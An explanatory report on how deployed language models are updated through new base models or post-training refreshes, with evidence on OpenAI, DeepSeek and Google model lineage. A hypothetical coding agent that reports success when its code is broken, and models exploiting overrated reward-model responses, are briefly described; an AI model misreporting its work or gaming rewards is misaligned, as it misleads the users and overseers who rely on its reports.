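# New base models and post-training updates: what each can learn from deployment

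## What are the two ways a deployed model gets updated?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. The weights normally stay fixed after a developer deploys the model, and conversations don't change them. For a model to learn from last month's users, someone has to train a new checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights.

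Developers update a deployed model in two ways. Occasionally they train a new network from scratch. This is the slow loop, or pretraining cycle, and it runs from one base model to the next. More often they train an existing network further and release the result as a point version or under a new date. This is the fast loop, or post-training refresh. Deployment-derived learning is any lasting change in a later model's weights, through either loop, that results from how people used an earlier model.

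Some people argue that a model that can't learn on the job will stay limited, however capable it is at release. Others reply that the next version learns from everyone's use at once, which no human employee can do. Whether that reply holds depends on what new base models and post-training updates can each learn from deployment.

### Pretraining

Pretraining trains a network on a very large corpus, starting from random weights. The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. Commercial labs disclose much less. OpenAI says only that it trained its gpt-oss models on "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge,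 and removed material that its filters flagged as harmful.

Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of $N$ tokens the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

A model's log-perplexity measures how well it predicts held-out text, which it never trained on, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 3.0 if it is 0.05. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over every token in the text.

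In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives losses on an internal test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. These correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token of 37%, 40% and a little over 45%. Pachocki associates these seemingly small improvements with the progression from fluent conversation to useful step-by-step reasoning to advanced work in mathematics and cybersecurity. He says nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss.

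Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the developer takes an existing base model and runs more next-token training on newer or more carefully selected text. The loss is the same, and the result is still a base model. Many developers call this "mid-training", but the terms are used inconsistently. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines mid-training as a stage whose compute and data needs fall between those of pretraining and post-training. It also notes that no definition is widely agreed on, and traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024.

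*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes mid-training, which keeps some general text in the mix, from continued pretraining, which switches entirely to specialised text. In the paper's experiments, on models with at most a billion parameters, keeping the general text improved performance on the target domain and helped the model retain what it had before. Both procedures are further next-token training of an existing base model, so this report calls either one "continued pretraining".

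In Olmo 3 this stage took 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and training on a further 50 to 100 billion taught the model to handle long documents. The mix leaned towards code, mathematics and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues also included instruction examples and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training.

### Post-training

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as the techniques that make a base model more useful for the tasks people bring to it, and groups them into three methods.

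The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. The resulting model answers when someone asks it a question. As in pretraining, the loss is next-token prediction, but it usually counts only the assistant's side of the exchange. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reruns the later training stages of the older OLMo 2, lists that objective. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the number of examples grew from about 10,000 in OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 to about a million in the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024.

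Preference training starts from comparisons: two responses to the same prompt and a verdict on which is better. In the classic version the developer first trains a reward model $r$ to predict the verdicts, then trains the language model $\pi$ to score well on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

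Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second term measures how far the model's responses have drifted from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the model would tend to find odd responses that the reward model overrates. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

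Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the predicted verdict with a check, so it uses problems with a testable outcome, such as a sum with a known answer or a bug with a test suite. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and the update makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Attempts can now be long. Lambert's slides reproduce a Microsoft AI chart from one day of a production run, in which the median software engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science.

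A current recipe may go through these methods many times. Several 2026 models add a last step in which the developer trains specialist models for separate domains, then merges their abilities into one model by distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs). According to Lambert's textbook, this distillation is usually on-policy, meaning that the model being trained writes the responses and the specialists correct them. On-policy data is generated by the same model version that is being trained, rather than by an older release or by people.

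### The slow loop, step by step

When people use a deployed model, some of what results is text that a future training corpus might contain. This includes code in public repositories, documentation, forum complaints, and conversation logs if the developer is allowed to train on them. Hardly any of this text is labeled as feedback about a model.

Next the developer gathers and selects training data. Ettinger and colleagues drew their pretraining mix from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, giving more weight to the better sources. They chose among candidate mixes by training small trial models and comparing them on groups of benchmarks, since trying every mix at full size would take far too much compute. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model then took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, including continued pretraining and long-document training.

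After the developer evaluates the new base on held-out text and benchmarks, the model still needs full post-training and then pre-release checks. Post-training took about 9 days for the original Olmo 3 Think 32B. Every pass through the slow loop that produces an assistant therefore includes post-training, so lessons from use can enter either when the base is trained or during post-training.

Those proportions come from a 2025 open model, and they seem to have flipped at the largest labs. Lambert's slides cite an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The exact shares aren't very reliable, because they come from an outside firm and the later quarters are estimates. Still, post-training updates can be fast and take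 a lot of compute.

### The fast loop, step by step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the clearest first-hand account of a refresh. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates aimed at personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training.

Users give feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two responses shown side by side, or change how they use the product. The developer turns some of this feedback into training material. OpenAI describes taking a pretrained base model, fine-tuning it on a broad set of ideal responses, and then running reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Staff test many small adjustments separately and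 then combine them into one candidate model.

A refresh can also continue earlier post-training instead of starting again from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 Think by extending their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days.

OpenAI ran the candidate model through benchmark suites and safety tests, and in-house experts spent time talking to it. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If the results looked good, OpenAI rolled the model out. It could also reverse a release, and took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o.

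User feedback can enter this loop twice. It can be used as a reward during training, where it directly shapes the weights. It is also used in the A/B test, where it helps decide which finished set of weights the public gets.

### What "new version" can mean

A new version number may mean a new base model, as when Olmo 3 followed OLMo 2, or an old base model with new post-training, as with the GPT-4o updates and Olmo 3.1 Think.

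Or the developer may have continued pretraining the old base model. DeepSeek built V3.1 by training the original V3 base checkpoint on another 839 billion tokens, in two phases devoted to long documents, and then post-training the result. Continued pretraining affects what a model could have learned since the last release, because it lets a developer add large amounts of new text without training a new base from scratch. The version number alone doesn't show whether a developer trained a new base, continued pretraining the old one, or only changed the post-training, and outsiders need to do some investigation to find out.

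Pretraining and post-training also overlap somewhat. Olmo 3's continued pretraining included instruction data, which used to be part of post-training, and Pachocki acknowledges that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases.

### Knowledge, behaviour and skill

What a model might learn from deployment also comes in different kinds.

Knowledge is the facts a model can state or use without looking them up. A tester can check for it by questioning the model with search turned off and no documents provided.

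Behaviour is how a model tends to respond when it could respond in several ways, including how long its answers are, what tone it takes and how readily it refuses. There may be no single right answer, so the test is to send a batch of ordinary prompts and count the words and refusals in the responses.

A skill is a procedure, such as debugging with tests, that the model can carry out reliably on new cases. Testing for a skill requires problems the model cannot have memorised and a way to check the results.

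A model's skills can improve greatly without any improvement in its factual recall. In the comparison table in *Olmo 3*, the newer Olmo 3.1 Think scores 83.3 on a benchmark of programming problems, while the older OLMo 2 Instruct of the same size scores 10.6. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model does worse, scoring 30.9 against 37.2. The two models differ in both base and post-training, so the scores don't show which stage caused each difference.

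The boundaries between knowledge, skill and behaviour are soft, though. Debugging is a skill, but it takes knowledge of the language and its tools. Running the tests before reporting that a task is finished involves both skill (whether the model can do it properly) and behaviour (whether it does it at all). Raschka's rule of thumb that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives access to it is useful, but it leaves open how much post-training adds of its own. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning rejects the idea that post-training is mostly a matter of style, because it now shapes reasoning strategies too.

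### Three lessons from one week

Suppose a developer runs a coding assistant, and the model could learn three things from a week of use. First, a popular software library has renamed a function, but the assistant keeps writing the old name. Second, users dislike its long answers. Third, when it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, it does better if it runs the tests before reporting success.

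The renamed function is a piece of knowledge. In the slow loop, it would enter as text, through the library's new documentation and public code that uses the new name. Continued pretraining could take in the same text sooner, if the developer collects it. In a refresh, it would have to arrive as examples, such as fine-tuning responses that use the new name, or programming problems that run against the new version of the library, so that code with the old name fails and gets no reward. The developer could also give the model the new documentation when it is used. That may well fix the problem, but it isn't deployment-derived learning because it doesn't change the weights.

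Users' dislike of long answers is about the model's behaviour, so preference training is the most direct way to address it. Users have already supplied the comparisons it needs, or something close to them. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar without waiting for user feedback, adjusting the lengths of responses in their preference data to encourage concise answers. Training a new base model offers no such obvious way to use the feedback. Developers could add concise exchanges to the corpus or to the instruction data of continued pretraining, but they would usually apply the preference data again once the base is ready.

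Running the tests first is a skill, with the overlap already noted. In some logged sessions the agent ran the tests, caught its mistake and fixed it, while in others it reported success when the code was broken. A refresh could include fine-tuning on the good sessions. It could also use the tasks as RLVR problems with hidden tests, so that checking first raises the reward and the model learns the habit from its own attempts. In the slow loop or in continued pretraining, the training data could include transcripts of the same sessions, alongside public text about how careful programmers work.

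## How often do developers train a new base, and how can outsiders tell?

Developers rarely announce which base a release uses. Outsiders look for evidence in the finished model, such as how accurately it answers questions about events in particular months, and compare it with prices, release dates and details the developer has inadvertently revealed. In November 2026 OpenAI also published measurements of its own base models, but these are of limited use for this question.

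### Stated and effective cutoffs

Outsiders can most easily check the knowledge cutoff, the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. OpenAI gives 30 September 2024 for GPT-5.1, 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5. A later date means that OpenAI added newer text, but it could have done so by training a new base or through continued pretraining of an existing one.

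An unchanged knowledge cutoff is also weak evidence that two models share a base. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but states in the Gemini 3 Pro model card that this model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one.

Stated cutoffs also tend to flatter the model. The last months before the cutoff may contribute very little text, so the model can be hazy about them. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, proposed measuring an effective cutoff instead. They collected dated versions of the same Wikipedia articles and measured how well a model predicted each version. If $D_t$ is the set of articles as they stood at date $t$, and $L(D_t)$ is the model's log-perplexity on them, the effective cutoff is

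$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_t \; L(D_t).$$

If a model predicts the spring 2021 wording of Wikipedia articles better than the 2022 wording, its knowledge of Wikipedia effectively stops in spring 2021, whatever cutoff the developer gives. Cheng and colleagues often found effective cutoffs well before the stated ones. They traced the gap to new web crawls, which contain a lot of old pages, and to deduplication, which should remove repeated text but misses many slightly different copies of the same article.

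The models in that study are old now, but the gap still exists. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends in July 2025 and that its knowledge is most reliable up to January 2025.

A base's cutoff limits how recent its lessons from deployment can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is ten months before that, so its base should contain no public discussion of GPT-5. GPT-5.2's stated cutoff is 24 days after the release, so its base could include discussion from those days.

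### Asking about dated events

The method in *Dated Data* needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, but companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) instead asks a model questions about news events, scores the answers, and looks for the dates at which the scores drop.

Finding such drops is a standard statistical problem called changepoint detection. Let $s_t$ be the average score on events from month $t$. A common method divides the timeline into segments and chooses the break dates $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_m$ that minimise

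$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\;\sum_{t=\tau_j+1}^{\tau_{j+1}} \left(s_t - \bar{s}_j\right)^2 + \lambda m,$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the average within segment $j$, and $\tau_0$ and $\tau_{m+1}$ are the ends of the timeline. Each extra break makes the segments fit better but costs a penalty $\lambda$, so small wobbles in the scores don't count as breaks. A model with two breaks may have had two helpings of text, a big one in pretraining and a thinner one later.

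Real accuracy curves seldom drop suddenly. People keep writing about an event for years, so an event from the month before the cutoff appears in far fewer training documents than a similar event from two years earlier. That alone makes accuracy decline gradually before the cutoff.

Forum users have tried something similar with deaths, which have exact dates. They ask several models about people who died in different months and plot accuracy by month of death. Two models that share a pretraining run should be weak on the same months, so similar curves are rough evidence of a shared base. On one such plot, GPT-5.5's accuracy drops around the end of 2024, nearly a year before its stated cutoff.

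Glitch tokens are another fingerprint. These are entries in a model's vocabulary that appeared so rarely in training that the model handles them strangely. Two models with the same vocabulary can have different glitch tokens if their training data differed.

### Did GPT-5.2 have a new base?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The short gap isn't evidence against a new base. Pretraining and post-training a frontier model takes more than a month, but OpenAI could have started the run long before it released GPT-5.1.

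The forum case that GPT-5.2 has a new base starts with curves of accuracy by date. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 seem to share a base. The models after GPT-4o dip in accuracy for late 2023, around GPT-4o's own cutoff, and then answer some questions about the first half of 2024 correctly. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI did some continued pretraining on the GPT-4o base. GPT-5.2 has no dip in late 2023. It does worse than the others on 2022 and 2023, and much worse on mid-2024 to mid-2025.

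Some circumstantial evidence also supports this. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, and $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2. This 40% increase is consistent with a bigger model, and by late 2025 OpenAI may have had enough servers with the memory to run one. A Microsoft blog post also described the GPT-5.2 series as having a new architecture.

This could be wrong in several ways. A model's accuracy on dated facts depends on how often it answers as well as on what it learned in training. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to express uncertainty more often, its accuracy would fall with no change of base. One person who ran such a test counted how often each model declined to answer, and didn't find the large change at GPT-5.2 that this explanation would require. It's harder to rule out that GPT-5.2 learned the facts but fails to use them. A model that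 treats the current date as mid-2024 may say that someone who died in 2025 is alive, even if the obituary was in its training data.

The curves could also come from extensive continued pretraining rather than a new base. If OpenAI had trained the old base further on text from 2023 to 2025, that could have filled in the late-2023 dip and weakened the model's recall of earlier years. Prices reflect what customers will pay as well as what a model costs to run. The new architecture isn't proof of a new base either, because DeepSeek has shown that a developer can change part of a model's architecture and keep the old weights.

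Codenames leave it unclear whether GPT-5.2 has a new base. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had fast-tracked a model codenamed Garlic. Other press reports described Garlic as the project in which OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems. Some forum users doubt that Garlic and GPT-5.2 are the same model, because Garlic was reportedly still in post-training on 2 December, nine days before GPT-5.2's release.

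GPT-5.2 almost certainly involved more than new post-training on GPT-5.1's base, because its stated knowledge cutoff is eleven months later. It seems somewhat more likely than not that OpenAI trained a new base from random weights.

### What OpenAI measured

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Most arguments about these numbers depend on how the average behind them works, so it helps to work through an example.

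Suppose the test text is the line of code "return total;" and the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits it into "return", " total" and ";". The model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. Dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of 0.77, close to the best values OpenAI has reported. The typical probability per token is $e^{-0.77}$, or about 46%.

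Now suppose another tokenizer treats " total;" as a single token. A model that predicts the line equally well gives this token a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The total is still 2.30, but it is divided by only two tokens, so the log-perplexity is 1.15. This makes the second model look much worse than the first, even though it is just as good at predicting the line.

OpenAI gives a few values in its text and plots the rest on a chart. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) describes where several other models fall and quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a score for the company's MAI-2 Base on the same test.

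| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 40% | thezvi, from OpenAI's chart |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | Suleyman |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | in the same range as MAI-2 | about 44% | Suleyman |
| Unnamed model that began producing notable mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | OpenAI |

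On thezvi's reading, OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. A huge drop follows by GPT-6.2, and then a further one to a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4. Most of that progress came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering, which this metric does not capture. Mint's *Explained* reproduces OpenAI's own list of the metric's limits, which includes this one.

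The test is narrow. It is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. thezvi notes that OpenAI admits the amount of data is small. This does limited harm to comparisons between models, because every model is tested on the same text. One company's code also isn't representative of much else, which is a bigger worry. Pachocki concedes that performance on code is a weak guide to what the oldest models, such as GPT-2, could do in general, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

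The tokenizer may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, and thezvi worries that the chart may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has roughly twice the vocabulary, so it tends to cut a text into fewer tokens. Without a correction, this would make the later models look worse than they are, as in the worked example, and the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could hide some progress. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the steep drop in 2026 if the models on both sides of that drop use the new tokenizer.

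Suleyman says the MAI-2 figure is directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. For other labs he suggests bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. In the example, "return total;" is 13 bytes long, and both models would score 0.26 bits per byte.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about trends in AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but doesn't rule it out.

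Even with perfect measurement, it would be hard to say how big an improvement is. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. A drop in loss from 0.82 to 0.76 removes 27% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only 12% if it is 0.3.

### Does a lower value mean a new base?

A lower value on a test made of code doesn't show that a developer trained a new base. Continued pretraining uses the same loss as pretraining, and developers often include a lot of code in it, so it could easily improve an old base's score on the test.

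GPT-5.3 may be an example. thezvi sees the improvement begin with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.3-Codex has the same price and stated cutoff as GPT-5.2, and forum users think the two almost certainly share a base. If both are right, OpenAI lowered the loss by training an existing base further. The curves on dated facts offer some support for this kind of further training, because GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-5.3 on facts from early 2025, although the two have the same stated cutoff.

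The base can also change while the line stays flat. The chart shows little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI made GPT-4o by training GPT-4 further. The two models have different tokenizers, and GPT-4o handles sound and images natively.

The chart's horizontal axis shows when each model was released or evaluated, which may be long after the run that produced it, so it doesn't help with timing. Raschka would like the axis to show training compute instead. Compute would also help with lineage, because a big jump in pretraining compute is much better evidence of a new run than a drop in the loss.

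A drop is stronger evidence of a new base when several other things change with it. With GPT-5.5, the stated cutoff moved, the price doubled, and factual recall improved. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, the model gained 14 points over GPT-5.4 on a benchmark that rewards factual recall and penalises wrong answers, and most of the gain came from recall. More post-training on the same base would be unlikely to produce that result.

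### OpenAI's releases

In this case OpenAI has also confirmed that the model has a new base, codenamed Spud, as thezvi relays in *GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the end of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

A stronger claim also circulated, that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. Owen makes it in *GPT-5.5 Released*, on the blog of a company that resells access to models, and treats everything from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 as post-training. The post-training label can't be quite right, because the stated cutoff moved by eleven months at GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 could still be the first full retraining since GPT-4.5 if OpenAI moved the cutoff by continued pretraining, but not if the forum inference about GPT-5.2 is correct.

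OpenAI's log-perplexity values don't distinguish between these accounts. If GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, it could be an old base trained further on newer text, or a new base that is no better at predicting OpenAI's code.

Outsiders have less evidence about later releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Forum users had predicted that GPT-5.6 would keep GPT-5.5's base and add more reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training", along with reinforcement learning and alignment.

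GPT-6 Astra's prices are consistent with a new and larger model. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol*, lists it at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, which could mean a smaller model, a more efficient way of running the same one, or just a price cut.

| Release | Date | Stated cutoff | Type of update | Confidence |
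|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2023 | New base | High |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | October 2023 | New base | High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | Continued pretraining of the GPT-4o base | Moderate, inferred from dated facts |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | September 2024 | Refresh | Moderate, same inference |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | August 2025 | Unknown: new base or continued pretraining | Leans towards new base |
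| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | August 2025 | Refresh, perhaps with continued pretraining | Moderate |
| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | August 2025 | Refresh, perhaps with continued pretraining | Moderate |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | December 2025 | New base | High, OpenAI's statement |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | | Unknown | Leans towards refresh |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | Probably new base | Moderate |
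| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | | Unknown | |

### DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it publishes its weights and explains how each release relates to the one before.

| Release | Date | Type of update |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | New base, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| R1 | January 2025 | Post-training of the V3 base for reasoning |
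| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Refresh |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Refresh |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Continued pretraining |
| V3.1-Terminus | September 2025 | Refresh |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Continued pretraining, with a new attention mechanism |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Refresh |
| V4 | April 2026 | New base |

DeepSeek used one pretraining run for about sixteen months and released eight models in that time, whose names could easily mislead outsiders. R1 sounded like a new model but was the V3 base with different post-training. V3.2-Exp sounded like a minor update, but DeepSeek had trained the network on more than 900 billion further tokens so that it could use sparse attention, which processes each token using a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. Because a developer can change a model's architecture in this way without pretraining a new base, Microsoft's remark about a new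 architecture is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 had one.

Google discloses less, though its model cards have a field for the parent model. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has no parent. Google lists Gemini 3 Pro as the parent of Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, but doesn't say how much further training was involved or what kind. Anthropic's system cards give training cutoffs but don't identify the base, so outsiders mostly have to guess at its models' lineage.

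### Why a base lasts as long as it does

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a new base or to do more post-training, and in 2024 and 2025 more post-training was the better use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, less than 0.2% of the total. A developer in that position could increase post-training twentyfold and add only about 3% to the total, whereas doubling pretraining would nearly double it. A year later, DeepSeek put the post-training of V3.2 at more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining.

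Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses this kind of cost comparison to explain why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, when every earlier GPT had taken far more than its predecessor. Methods for training models to reason had made extra post-training unusually productive, but applying them at full scale to a base as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and therefore more time. OpenAI faced competition, and it could release a better model sooner by using a smaller base.

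Chips were scarce as well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch's Josh You, who estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have meant training GPT-5 with $10^{27}$ operations, which by his estimate required at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit roughly half its GPUs for three months while also serving ChatGPT and running experiments. He also calculates that making each model a hundred times larger than the last would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year if models came every two years, and about fivefold if they came every three.

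GPT-4.5's results gave developers little reason to scale up pretraining. Josh You believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch's researchers still expected pretraining to grow again once there were enough chips, and expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the GPT-6 compute figure needed to test this forecast, but its emphasis on pretraining at the launch of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with it.

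These constraints apply mainly to a bigger base. A new base of about the same size is much cheaper, and making one every few months can make economic sense. Suppose a developer spends $250 million a month running a popular model. A new base that delivers the same quality for 40% less would save $100 million a month, so a training run that costs less than this would pay for itself in the first month. Frontier training runs in 2024 cost an estimated tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while OpenAI was spending billions a year on running its models.

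This calculation leaves out most of the drawbacks of switching to a new base. A released model has been carefully tuned at every stage, and a new base can bring back problems that post-training had already fixed. The developer also kept the old base because it turned out well, so a new run may not beat it at the first attempt, even with a better recipe. The staff who spend months finding out can't work on anything else during that time.

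Some forum users think OpenAI deliberately staggers its progress. They suggest that it releases a new base with just enough reinforcement learning to slightly outperform the current flagship, then scales up the reinforcement learning over the next few versions until the following base is ready. Under this hypothesis, GPT-5.1 would be the GPT-4o base after heavy reinforcement learning, GPT-5.2 would be a second base after light reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.5 would be the first release on a third. Users would then see a series of modest improvements even when the bases differ a lot.

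DeepSeek's growing spending on post-training shows that a developer can keep improving one base this way, whether the extra training creates new skills or brings out what the base could already do. The evidence for OpenAI is thin, because the hypothesis depends on GPT-5.2 having a new base and no outsider knows how much reinforcement learning each version received. Competition would also produce frequent small releases, even if OpenAI had no plan to smooth them out. Buntz describes GPT-5.2 as the end of six weeks in which Google and Anthropic both released models that outranked GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's chief executive reportedly declared a "code red".

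### Is it still a year or more?

In 2024 and 2025, the bases behind flagship models were generally a year or more apart. OpenAI apparently built its main models on the GPT-4o base from May 2024 until at least November 2025. GPT-4.5 came out in the middle of that period but never replaced that base. DeepSeek's gap of sixteen months also fits this pattern.

The old rule probably stopped being true at OpenAI in 2026. If GPT-6 Astra has a new base, it arrived less than five months after GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.2 had one too, OpenAI released three new bases in nine months. The rule still holds only if GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both used existing bases, and then continued pretraining would have to account for nearly all of the steep fall in log-perplexity. That is possible but seems unlikely. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and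 compute. It also reports OpenAI's statement that AI had meaningful input into the design of its latest models, and new designs usually require new training runs.

Pachocki also thinks AI could produce a large number of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If he is right, base models will go out of date faster and developers will have more reason to replace them.

The gap between training cutoff and release has also shrunk. GPT-5.1 came out more than thirteen months after its stated cutoff, and GPT-5.5 less than five months after its own. A complaint about a coding assistant posted in November 2025 could therefore have influenced GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, if OpenAI collected it and enough other people had written the same thing.

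## What user data can reach each loop?

The November 2025 complaint that might have influenced GPT-5.5 was a public post, so any developer's crawler could have collected it. Most use of a model leaves only a private conversation log. A developer can train on that log only if the user's terms permit it and the log still exists when the developer assembles the training data.

### From a conversation to the weights

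Suppose a programmer asks the coding assistant to update a script. The assistant uses the old name of the renamed function, the script crashes, and the programmer pastes in the error message. The assistant then corrects the name, and the programmer keeps the second version after shortening a comment.

The developer could add the whole transcript to a corpus for pretraining or continued pretraining. The model would then learn to predict the programmer's words and the error message as well as the assistant's code. Fine-tuning would use the programmer's words as the prompt and the corrected script as the target.

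Post-training can also use the programmer's reactions. The complaint suggests the first script was bad, the kept code suggests the second was better, and the edit points to something still wrong with it. A developer can turn these reactions into comparisons for preference training, or into rewards for reinforcement learning, as the company behind the code editor Cursor does.

The user reactions a developer can see depend on the product. A company that runs its own app can record ratings, retries and edits. A company that sells access through an API, the interface other software uses to call a model, sees the requests and responses but often can't tell whether anyone kept the code the model wrote.

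### What the terms allow

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike its competitors, did not train on consumer chats (heise online, *Opt-out required*, 2025). Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who want to keep using Claude must choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic hopes the data will improve coding, analysis and reasoning in later models.

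The permission covers new chats and any old ones the user resumes. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use the entire conversation and data from Claude for Chrome. The company excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the chat.

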